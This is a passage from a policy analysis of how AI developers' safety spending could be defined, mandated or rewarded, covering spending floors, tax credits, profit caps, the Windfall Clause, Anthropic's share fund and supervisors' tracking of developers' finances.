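Suppose the example developer's $30bn research budget includes four kinds of work that someone could reasonably call safety. The amounts are invented.

| Work included in the definition | Cost | Running total | Share of research budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities | $3bn | $3bn | 10% |
| Content moderation | $1bn | $4bn | 13% |
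| Security | $2bn | $6bn | 20% |
| Training models to be helpful and follow instructions | $4bn | $10bn | 33% |

Under the narrowest definition the developer is $7bn short of a one-third floor. Under the widest it complies exactly, without doing anything new.

**Content moderation** prevents harm by stopping people from using a model for fraud or abuse. But a company needs it anyway to keep its customers and comply with existing law, and its cost rises with the number of users rather than with the danger of the next model.

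**Security** spending is harder to classify. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. A stolen model could do great damage. But the clusters also protect trade secrets, which the company would want to guard even if its models were harmless.

**Training for helpfulness** often uses the same methods as alignment research, but it is the kind of safety work that customers already pay for.

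Monitoring could distort the figures even more. If OpenAI's 20% overhead applied to all of a developer's computing, monitoring would use a sixth of the total (0.2 ÷ 1.2). That would meet half of a requirement to devote a third of computing power to safety, before the developer did any safety research. Monitoring a dangerous system is valuable, but it is an operating cost, and a minimum meant to produce new methods should not let it replace research.

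Bengio and his co-authors list nine areas of research that should be funded from the third of spending they would reserve for safety. These include dangerous capabilities, honest behaviour, reducing bias, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They say some kinds of robustness improve as models get bigger. A developer could therefore claim that part of an ordinary training run was safety spending. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, notes that scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, so ordinary progress can look like progress in safety.

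A usable definition would cover work whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce severe harm to people outside the company. The law could then list what qualifies and set fixed fractions for mixed work, so companies and auditors would not have to argue about motives every year. If alignment and testing counted in full, security at half and nothing else counted, the example developer would have $4bn of safety spending, or 13%.

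The definition of safety spending and the minimum rate have to be set together. A floor of 15% under the narrowest definition would require $4.5bn and produce $1.5bn of new safety work. A floor of one third under the widest definition would produce no new work, even though the rate is more than twice as high.

### Tying safety spending to growth in computing

Another possible rule would let a developer increase its spending on computing only if its safety spending grew at least as fast. If the example developer wanted to raise its computing spending from $20bn a year to $30bn, it would also have to raise its safety spending by at least half, from $3bn to $4.5bn.

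The rule is attractive because nobody has to know the right share. But it favours developers that have neglected safety. A rival with the same computing bill but $200m of safety spending would have to add only $100m. A fairer version would require a set amount of new safety spending for each new dollar spent on computing. If that amount were 20 cents, both companies would have to add $2bn.

Developers' spending may also grow too fast for the rule to work well. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39bn to $5.56bn, according to its prospectus, which Gan cites. Safety spending would have had to quadruple as well. A company can rent four times as many chips, but it would struggle to find four times as many good safety researchers in a year, especially if all its rivals were hiring too. Some of the money would probably go to work of little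 value or to existing work relabelled as safety.

Spending also understates growth in computing power. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2023 that chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. At those rates, a developer with a flat computing budget could do the equivalent of 3.5 times as much training after a year, without the rule requiring any extra safety spending. The rule would also have to specify how it applies to existing contracts, such as Anthropic's long-term commitments to buy and lease computing capacity.

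Amodei prefers to link capability to safety results. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI made a similar proposal within hours. It wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability level, measured partly by how well the model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that text-prediction scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

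Safety results are a better target for regulation than spending, since a developer could spend $10bn on safety and still have an unsafe model. The argument for a spending minimum is that a regulator can measure spending now, while nobody can yet measure safety reliably enough to set a threshold. The required spending could also fund research into better safety measurements.

### Minimum spending rules in other industries

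The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, sets a minimum "medical loss ratio". Health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or 85% for plans sold to large employers. The calculation excludes taxes and some fees and uses a three-year average. An insurer that spends too little must refund the difference. For example, an insurer with $1bn of premiums from individuals and a ratio of 76% owes its customers $40m.

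The refund is a good design because the regulator doesn't have to prove bad intentions or negotiate a fine. A spending floor for AI could work the same way. The example developer, which fell $7bn short of its one-third floor, would pay that amount into an independent fund for safety research. It could not keep the money even if it failed to find good projects, and the fund would continue to support research if the company closed its own safety team.

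The effects on medical costs are less encouraging. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers that were below the minimum when the rule was introduced with those already above it. The insurers below it increased their spending on claims by almost exactly their shortfall, about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. Premiums did not change, although the rule was meant to make insurance cheaper. Some of the extra care may have helped patients, but a minimum rewards spending whether or not it buys anything useful. An AI developer could likewise meet one by overpaying for computing.

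Insurers also had reason to relabel costs, because spending on "quality improvement" counts towards the minimum but administration does not. The US health department tightened the rules in 2022 after it found insurers counting overheads as quality improvement and paying doctors bonuses that mainly reduced the refunds they owed.

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above a certain size to spend 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on social causes, such as education and health. At first a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021 it generally has to transfer the unspent money to a public fund or to a special account for projects already under way. Activities that are part of a company's normal business don't count, which prevents some relabelling of ordinary spending as social spending. The same exclusion would be hard to apply to AI developers,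 because making their own models safe is part of their normal business.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies spending less than 2% increased their spending, while large companies spending more than 2% cut theirs. A minimum can become the normal amount. There is little risk of this with a minimum of one third, since no developer is known to spend close to that. But a minimum of 5% of research computing would be below Anthropic's estimate of its own share, and might give the company an excuse to spend less.

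Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) estimated that the Indian rule also lowered the share prices of affected companies by about 4% on average. Basing the requirement on profit, as India does, would be a poor choice for AI. The example developer would owe 2% of $5bn, or $100m, and a developer with losses would owe nothing.

China requires companies in dangerous industries to set money aside for work safety and spend it on listed purposes such as ventilation, gas monitoring, protective equipment and training. The rate depends on the danger. Under rules revised in 2022, an open-pit coal mine sets aside 5 yuan per tonne of coal, an ordinary underground mine 15 yuan, and a mine prone to sudden bursts of gas 50 yuan. Chemical companies set aside a percentage of revenue, at rates that fall to 0.2% on the largest amounts.

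A mine's owner cannot easily hide how much coal the mine produced or how much gas is in the rock, so these rates are much easier to apply than any ranking of AI models by risk. The list of purposes is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a mine has gas monitors. Deaths in Chinese coal mines have fallen greatly since the early 2000s, but the government also closed thousands of small mines and tightened inspections over the same period, so it is hard to know how much the funds contributed.

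### A tax credit or a general duty instead

Americans for Responsible Innovation would reward safety spending instead of requiring it. Its proposed tax credit would let a company subtract 25% of its qualifying safety spending from its tax bill. To qualify, the company would have to spend more than the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and keep a public policy on how it manages the risks of more capable models. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios reported that the group tried to persuade Republicans to include it in the 2025 budget bill because it thought they would accept incentives more readily than new regulation. Arbel was still arguing for such a credit in April 2026.

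The proposal leaves unclear whether the credit would cover all qualifying spending or only the increase. If the example developer raised its safety spending from $3bn to $3.1bn, a credit on the whole amount would be worth $775m, in return for $100m of new work. A credit on the increase would be worth $25m. Crediting only the increase would be much better value for taxpayers, but the increase would need to be measured against a baseline of several years, as under a matching rule. Otherwise a company could cut its spending to $1bn one year, restore it to $3bn the next and claim $500m. A developer without taxable profits would get nothing at first, unless the government paid the credit in cash.

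Arbel compares the idea to the US tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects they chose, and hundreds of new treatments followed. He thinks AI developers are in the same position. He accepts that safety work can be hard to tell apart from capability work, but argues that a company would risk its reputation and gain little by diverting a modest subsidy into capabilities, which it already has every reason to fund. He underestimates the temptation to relabel capability work as safety work, because a developer could claim the credit on training it was going to do anyway, without diverting any money. The temptation would be greater under a floor, where relabelling could save the example developer $7bn.

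The European Union has chosen a general duty. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits them to giving appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, to the people who manage the most serious risks. The code sets no percentage, so a company with a safer model can spend less, and no company gains by relabelling other work as safety to reach a target. But a regulator would find it hard to prove that a budget was inappropriate, much as Ofwat had to argue over whether Thames Water's dividends were justified.

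Legislators could make that duty easier to enforce by requiring every developer to publish its safety spending under a common definition, and to give reasons if the spending falls below a stated share. India began this way, requiring companies to explain a shortfall before it required them to spend the money. The published figures would give legislators a basis for setting a rate, which they now lack, but would be of little use unless someone outside the company could check them.

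## Profit caps, windfall clauses and pledged shares

AI developers have also voluntarily promised to limit their investors' profits or give away some of their gains. On paper, these promises involve far more money than any spending floor, but none reserves a set share for safety work. Most of the money would arrive only after a developer had become extremely profitable or valuable.

### OpenAI's profit cap

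OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $10m and their share of the profits came to $1.5bn, they would receive $1bn and the nonprofit would get the other $500m. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. According to the legal scholar Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the cap also applied to employees' stakes.

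The nonprofit could have spent this money on anything that served its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone, whether safety research or cash payments to the public. OpenAI was still losing money when it dropped the cap, so the nonprofit doesn't seem to have received any profits this way.

In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to replace the structure. In April 2025, three Nobel laureates and others signed a public letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change, Weiss reports. OpenAI revised its plans and completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power to appoint the company's board. It received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130bn, and the right to more if the share price rises more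 than tenfold over 15 years.

Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing from investors' stakes until the investors reached their limits, and everything after that. Its shares now entitle it to about a quarter of any payout from the start. If the limits of all the capped holders added up to $1tn (an invented figure) and OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2tn, the nonprofit would have received $200bn under the cap but would get $312bn from its shares. If OpenAI paid out $3tn, the nonprofit would have received $2tn under the cap but would get only $780bn from its shares. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at a total payout of about $1.35tn. The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, and unless that happens, the nonprofit is probably better off with the shares.

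The Foundation initially promised $25bn for health research and "AI resilience" (defences against the risks that AI creates). This is closer to a safety commitment than anything in the old profit cap. But the Foundation did not say at the time how it would divide the money, and defending society against AI is different from making OpenAI's own models safer.

### Whether a cap makes owners more careful

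The cap was meant partly to give investors less reason to put profit ahead of the public interest. Weiss doubts that caps do this, partly because investors can profit in other ways. Large technology companies often invest in AI developers to get early access to technology and staff or to find customers for their own products, and a cap on their shares does not limit these benefits.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1bn in a developer under a tenfold cap and also sells it $10bn of computing capacity a year at a 30% profit margin. The cap limits the return on the investment to $10bn in total, while the sales bring in $3bn of profit a year. After four years the company has earned more from the sales than the cap allows it to earn from its shares. The draft payout limit would not restrict the profit from these sales either, as long as the developer paid the market price.

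Weiss also argues that a cap makes investors more averse to financial risk. They become less willing to give up value now for a chance of larger gains later, and stricter safety standards may be that kind of trade.

For example, suppose an investor can receive at most $10bn from its stake. If the developer releases its next model now, the stake will certainly be worth $8bn. If the developer first spends a year on safety work, customers may come to trust it more than its rivals, making the stake worth $20bn, or a rival may take the market, leaving the stake worth $2bn. These two outcomes are equally likely.

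| Choice | Average value without a cap | Average value with a $10bn cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | $8bn | $8bn |
| Delay for safety work | $11bn | $6bn |

A cap would change the investor's preference from delaying the release to releasing now, because it halves the investor's gain in the good outcome but doesn't reduce the loss in the bad one.

However, by the same arithmetic, a cap favours safety when the dangerous choice is also the riskier bet financially. If an early release would leave the stake worth either $20bn or $2bn, and a delay would leave it worth $8bn for certain, the capped investor would choose the delay. A race to build a much more capable model looks more like this case, so the criticism seems weaker for the decisions that worry safety researchers most.

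A cap also matters only if some possible outcomes exceed it. A 100-fold cap on a $1bn investment is $100bn, too high to affect either choice above. If every possible outcome were above the cap, the investor would get the same money whatever the developer did and would have no financial reason to oppose a delay, which is presumably what OpenAI was hoping for.

Weiss also warns that unusual structures may put off the investors and staff a responsible developer needs. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this. It raised billions of dollars under its profit cap, but some later investors made part of their money conditional on a restructuring.

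### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached an unprecedented level. It suggested a threshold of annual profits, before income tax, equal to about 1% of world output. A company close to the threshold would donate small amounts, and the rate would rise with profits to a maximum of 50%. OpenAI helped fund the research, but no leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

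Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, as with income tax. On an illustrative scale, a company would donate none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%. The table applies this scale with world output at $120tn.

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation | Share of profit donated |
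| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5bn (the example developer) | 0.004% | nothing | 0% |
| $600bn | 0.5% | $4.8bn | 0.8% |
| $1.2tn | 1% | $10.8bn | 0.9% |
| $3tn | 2.5% | $371bn | 12% |
| $15tn | 12.5% | $3.67tn | 24% |

The example developer's profits would have to grow 24-fold before it owed anything, and 240-fold before it reached the 20% band. The largest technology companies already earn around $120bn a year, where the 1% band starts, but they would owe very little.

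O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want the money to support people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality. They would choose a distribution method that is effective as philanthropy, politically legitimate, protected from improper influence and acceptable to the developers. The clause does not require any of the money to go to safety. Even if it did, the money would come late, because a company earning 1% of world output would already have built and sold the systems that needed the safety work.

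US company directors must act in the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law still lets them promise away half its profits in a windfall clause, because the expected cost is low. If a company had a one in 1,000 chance of ever owing $371bn, for instance, the promise would cost it $371m on average. In return, it could expect better relations with its staff, customers and governments.

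This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. The expected cost rises with the chance of a windfall, and investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn must have thought very large profits were at least possible. If the chance were one in 20, the same promise would have an expected cost of $18.6bn, and directors would find it harder to justify as good public relations. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, so they may be freer than ordinary companies to make such a promise.

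### The problem of raising money under the clause

The most serious objections to the Windfall Clause concern its effect on investment. Suppose a project would earn 20% a year before tax, the tax rate is 25% and the company is in the 50% donation band. Tax takes 5 percentage points and the donation takes 10, leaving investors with 5%, or 7.5% if the company can deduct the donation from its taxable profit. Many investors could earn more elsewhere at less risk, so the company would drop a project it would otherwise have built.

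Supporters of the clause accept that it would discourage some investment but think the benefits outweigh this. They also argue that profits on this scale would probably come with large harms to outsiders. They compare the clause to a fuel tax that pays for road repairs. The tax doesn't match road wear exactly, but it comes close enough to be useful.

A company bound by the clause would also have to compete for investment with rivals that were not. If those rivals could offer investors higher returns, the developers most willing to share their profits would find it hardest to raise capital, and a less public-spirited company would be more likely to develop advanced AI first.

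O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies donate shares instead of cash, or sell new investors shares that rank ahead of the donation. Neither seems to help much. Donating shares instead of cash makes little difference to the owners, because a company that owes $1bn in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1bn in shares can issue them and spend $1bn buying back existing shares. Ranking ahead of the donation matters only if there isn't enough money for everyone, and a company with windfall profits would have plenty.

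Exempting new shares from the clause would help new investors, but it would also create an easy way out. Suppose a company with 80 shares signs a clause with a top rate of 50%, then issues 10 exempt shares. The clause now covers only 80 of its 90 shares, so the top rate on the company's profits falls to

50% × 80 ÷ 90 = 44.4%

If the company issues another 310 exempt shares, the rate falls to 10%. A start-up that signed early, sold shares in several funding rounds and paid its staff in shares could end up with only 1% of its shares under the clause, which would make its top rate 0.5%. It could then buy back those shares and owe nothing.

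A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage without exemptions. Supporters of the clause still tend to prefer a voluntary promise, because they would have to persuade only a few companies and think company policy would be easier to make permanent. The exemption for new shares shows how much that permanence depends on how the clause is worded.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

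Anthropic pledged shares instead of profits. On October 18, 2026, a month before its listing, it announced it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. At the offer price, 5% of the company was worth about $75bn.

The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that these additions are discretionary and that Anthropic has not explained how it will calculate the milestones. The method could make a large difference to the fund's stake. Suppose the baseline is $1.5tn and the company's value doubles to $3tn. If the milestones are $750bn apart (half the baseline), the company has passed two and the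 fund could own 9%, worth $270bn. If each milestone is 50% above the last, the company has passed only one, at $2.25tn, and the fund could own 7%, worth $210bn.

As of October 21, the plan still needed stockholders' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have announced a result since. Kahawatungu reported that the company's prospectus, filed on October 26, still included the plan. Approval should be easy to get if it takes only an ordinary vote, because the founders control just over half of the votes on general matters.

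The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares would stay within the group until the fund sold or gave them away. The shares will carry no votes while the fund holds them, according to thezvi. Since Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends, the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise cash. The buyers would provide that cash, but other shareholders would lose out by owning a smaller part of the company. A payout limit would not stop such donations, because the recipients are not the company's owners.

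Anthropic has described the permitted uses only broadly. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, Anthropic may make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and it gave AI's effects on jobs as an example. The company had already committed $200m to studying those effects, but said "bolder approaches may be needed". It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions.

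The fund doesn't have to spend any of its money on safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic will keep its own safety research in the business, outside the fund, because it thinks the research has commercial value as well as public benefits. That may be sensible, but the research budget will still have to compete with Anthropic's other spending. The fund could still give money to outside safety researchers. If it sold $75bn of shares evenly over ten years and gave them a tenth of the proceeds, they would receive $750m a year. But their income would depend on Anthropic's share price, which might make them reluctant to publish findings that could lower it.

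The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the pledge as 80% of their equity. A pledge that covered only the equity they still hold would leave out the $1.96bn they received in the listing.

According to Anthropic's revised prospectus, the founders together held about 1.70 billion shares at the end of September, including some stock options. After the sales in the listing, they held about 1.68 billion, worth $139bn at the offer price. If they gave away 80%, they would donate about $111bn and keep $28bn, or around $4bn each.

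About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. Anthropic estimates that the fund, the founders' pledges and this programme together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. The founders' pledges make up about 7.5% of the company and the fund 5%, so the employee programme presumably accounts for most of the remaining 7.5%. None of these pledges is known to require spending on safety, though individual donors may choose to fund it.

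Pledging a fixed share avoids the distortion that a cap can cause, because it reduces every payout by the same proportion. In the earlier example, a founder who kept 20% of the stake would keep $1.6bn on average if the developer released now and $2.2bn if it delayed, so delaying would still be the better bet. But for the same reason, the pledge would not make a founder turn down a dangerous gamble with a higher average return. A founder who cares about the charities also has another reason to want the company to grow, since the charities would get more money.

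### Giving the public a stake

Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that the company give the shares directly to the public, The Straits Times reported. Some politicians and developers had already been discussing public ownership for months. Altman met Senator Sanders in or shortly before June 2026 to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026). President Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public.

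OpenAI has reportedly floated a stake of 5%, while Sanders's bill would give the government half of each AI business. A company with 100 shares could create a 5% stake by issuing about 5.3 new ones, but would have to issue 100 to create a 50% stake. Neither would take cash out of the company, but both would dilute existing owners, and Sanders's bill would cut their part of the business in half. That would make it much harder to sell shares to new investors if they feared that the government might do the same again.

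A public stake would also give the government a financial interest in the company's growth. Suppose a safety regulator delayed a model, reducing the developer's value by $100bn. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $5bn, while one with half would lose $50bn and might pressure the regulator. But if the shares carried votes, a government with half of them might be able to order the delay itself.

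These plans aim to share wealth. WTOP News reports that Anthropic's policy framework, published that June, covers three levels of disruption, with unemployment at 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. It suggests public wealth funds and shared equity only for the last of these. Amodei has also suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. Neither idea would require developers to do more safety work.

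A legislature could reserve part of the public's dividends for safety research, but this would probably raise little money for years. If the example developer paid out the $2bn that the staged limit allows, the government would receive $100m from a 5% stake or $1bn from a 50% stake. The whole $1bn would cover a seventh of the $7bn by which the developer would fall short of a one-third spending floor. The research would get nothing if the developer paid no dividend.

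## Checking the figures at private companies with unusual ownership

To enforce a payout limit or a spending floor, a supervisor must track a developer's money. This is hard at the leading AI companies because some have shareholders that are also their suppliers, some are part of much larger groups, and none is known to report safety spending in its accounts.

### Where money can leave each developer

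A payout limit on any of the five leading US developers should probably cover the developer's whole corporate group, but each group would still have a way to move value outside the limit.

| Developer | Where the limit should apply | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The corporation and its subsidiaries | Microsoft's share of revenue |
| Anthropic | The company and its subsidiaries, including its charitable fund | Cloud companies' profits on their contracts with it |
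| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Cuts to the AI unit's safety budget |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | Cuts to the AI unit's safety budget |
| xAI | SpaceX | Favourable deals with Elon Musk's other companies |

In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft received about 27% of the shares and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, received about 26%. A $2bn dividend would have paid Microsoft about $540m and the Foundation about $520m.

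Microsoft also kept a contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports at the time put at 20%. OpenAI pays this before it calculates its earnings. At the example developer, a 20% share would be $12bn a year, more than twice its earnings of $5bn, and a payout limit would not affect it. Microsoft provided money and computing power in return, so the payments aren't simply a disguised dividend, but nobody can say what the market price of such an unusual deal would be. A workable rule might leave existing agreements alone and count any later increase in the percentage as a payout.

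Because the Foundation is an owner, a gift to it from the corporation would count as a payout under the draft rule. Lawmakers may want to exempt gifts that the Foundation has to spend on independent safety research.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Boards decide on dividends, so these directors could refuse one. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

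Anthropic told investors that the special shares held by its trust and its founders give no right to the company's money. Dividends would go to the ordinary shares that the public can buy and to non-voting shares, most of which belong to business partners. A rule that identified owners by their votes would therefore miss Amazon and Google, each of which had a stake worth more than $100bn at the offer price. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon also held $6.2bn of notes that convert into shares and had an option to invest another $20bn. The definition of an owner should include people and companies with non-voting shares, convertible notes or options.

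Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic records their commissions under sales and marketing, and figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* imply that this category cost roughly $3bn in that half-year. If a cloud company that resold $10bn of Claude a year raised its commission by five percentage points, it would receive another $500m a year without Anthropic paying a dividend.

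Anthropic can also pay a supplier with securities. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, describes an agreement under which Anthropic may issue up to $42bn of convertible notes to Broadcom, a chip company, to cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42bn, the higher rate would add about $1.7bn a year in interest. Conversion would give the noteholder shares worth $49.4bn, a gain of $7.4bn at other shareholders' expense.

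Broadcom bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, so it is an owner too. The discount on the shares takes no cash out of Anthropic and needn't count as a payout. The extra interest leaves less money for everything else, and it counts as a payout or not depending on whether an unrelated lender would have asked for the same terms.

Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models within "Alphabet-level activities", a line that also contains other shared costs. Google DeepMind's British company files its own accounts, but it earns its revenue mainly by charging other Alphabet companies for research. Alphabet therefore has a lot of control over the profit DeepMind reports, which is one reason for the draft rule to cover the whole group. Meta has long divided its accounts between its apps and Reality Labs, its headset and glasses business, without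 a separate result for AI.

A limit on the whole group would apply to much larger sums. In 2024 Alphabet spent about $62bn on buybacks and $7bn on dividends, out of a net profit of about $100bn. In the band that limits payouts to 40% of earnings, it would have had to cut them by roughly $30bn. Meta spent about $30bn on buybacks and $5bn on dividends that year.

Alphabet could meet a group-wide payout limit and still cut DeepMind's safety team. The law should limit payouts by the whole group and require the AI unit to account separately for its safety spending. Restricting how much money the parent can take out of the unit, as rules for water companies do, seems less urgent because Alphabet and Meta mostly put money into their AI work. That could change if AI became their main source of profit.

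**xAI**, which makes the Grok models, merged with SpaceX early in 2026. SpaceX then raised $75bn in a June listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25bn a month, or $15bn a year, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX's AI business could look profitable if the company recorded this income there, but could show a large loss if it recorded the income elsewhere. A limit on the whole group would avoid disputes about where the income belongs.

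Musk also runs Tesla, which has sold battery systems to xAI. When one person influences both the buyer and the seller, a supervisor can't assume the price is fair. Listed companies must disclose large transactions with their directors, executives and major shareholders, which would at least give the supervisor a list to start from.

### Anthropic's computing commitments

Most of the money Anthropic expects to pay out over the next few years will go to suppliers under contracts it has already signed. Its November 10 prospectus amendment listed $900.9bn of these purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That was $5.5bn more than the company had reported eight days earlier. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6bn of the total before the end of 2030.

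How easily Anthropic could get out of these contracts varies a great deal.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn by April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
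| SpaceX, on the terms of May 2026 | $1.25bn a month until May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

The first three minimums add up to $276.2bn. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data centre delays payment.

A contract's headline amount can be far more than the developer is committed to pay. The SpaceX contract was worth about $44bn at the full price, but Anthropic could leave after paying for roughly three more months, or $3.75bn. A supervisor who wants to know how much money a developer has free for safety needs the smaller figure.

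Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518bn was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That percentage can't safely be applied to the $900.9bn, because the two totals include different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives the same warning about these published estimates generally. The official total is also incomplete. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company expected another $150bn to $175bn of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts, and left them out of the $895.4bn it reported at the time.

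Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8bn of future services, which is 15% of the $70.7bn that Anthropic has to pay for computing and other commitments in the twelve months from the end of September.

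So far the fixed bills have helped the company's results. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the capacity the company had ordered in advance. But if revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had been a fifth lower and the bills unchanged, computing would have cost 74% of revenue instead of 59%.

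In a downturn, safety researchers' salaries would be among the few large costs that management could cut quickly. This is probably the best argument for applying a safety reserve to a company that pays no dividends. Because the bills continue, the commitments also make a pause in training more expensive, but not impossible. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", so the company could presumably sell much of the idle capacity to customers or use it for safety research.

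Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on its buying more computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15bn in $5bn instalments as Anthropic reaches set amounts of capacity. Money on these terms is much less useful for safety work than money from ordinary investors, so a supervisor should not count all of a developer's credit as available for safety work.

### What private and listed companies disclose

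A private US company generally doesn't have to publish accounts. When it sells shares to private investors, it usually files a short notice of how much it raised. An unlisted company has to start reporting publicly only if it has more than $10m in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 holders who don't meet the legal tests for wealthy or expert investors. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count towards either number of holders, so a developer can grow very large before it has to report.

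A Delaware public benefit corporation must also tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has pursued its public purpose. It doesn't have to publish this statement or have anyone check it. Lawmakers could easily require companies to include safety spending in the statement and publish it. The OpenAI Foundation, like most US charities, has to publish an annual tax return, but the return covers the charity's money and not the corporation's safety budget.

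Outsiders can learn some of a private company's finances from other companies' reports. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's finances this way before Anthropic published its own figures. Amazon's quarterly report listed its Anthropic convertible notes and the credit it had offered the company, and investment funds that held Anthropic shares reported what they thought the shares were worth. SpaceX's prospectus revealed the price of its computing contract with Anthropic five months before Anthropic's prospectus came out. None of these documents could show how Anthropic divided its spending between safety and other work.

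Going public forces a company to disclose much more, though fairly late. Anthropic gave regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026, but had published no audited figures by early September, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The rules required it to publish the draft at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, and it did so on October 26. The table of its contractual obligations was blank in that version, as it had been in the original draft and five confidential amendments. Anthropic filled it in on November 2, only 17 days before trading began. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, so securities regulators can already see figures that the public can't.

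A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, along with its main risks and its large transactions with insiders. Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the reports. These disclosures can be useful for safety. For example, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

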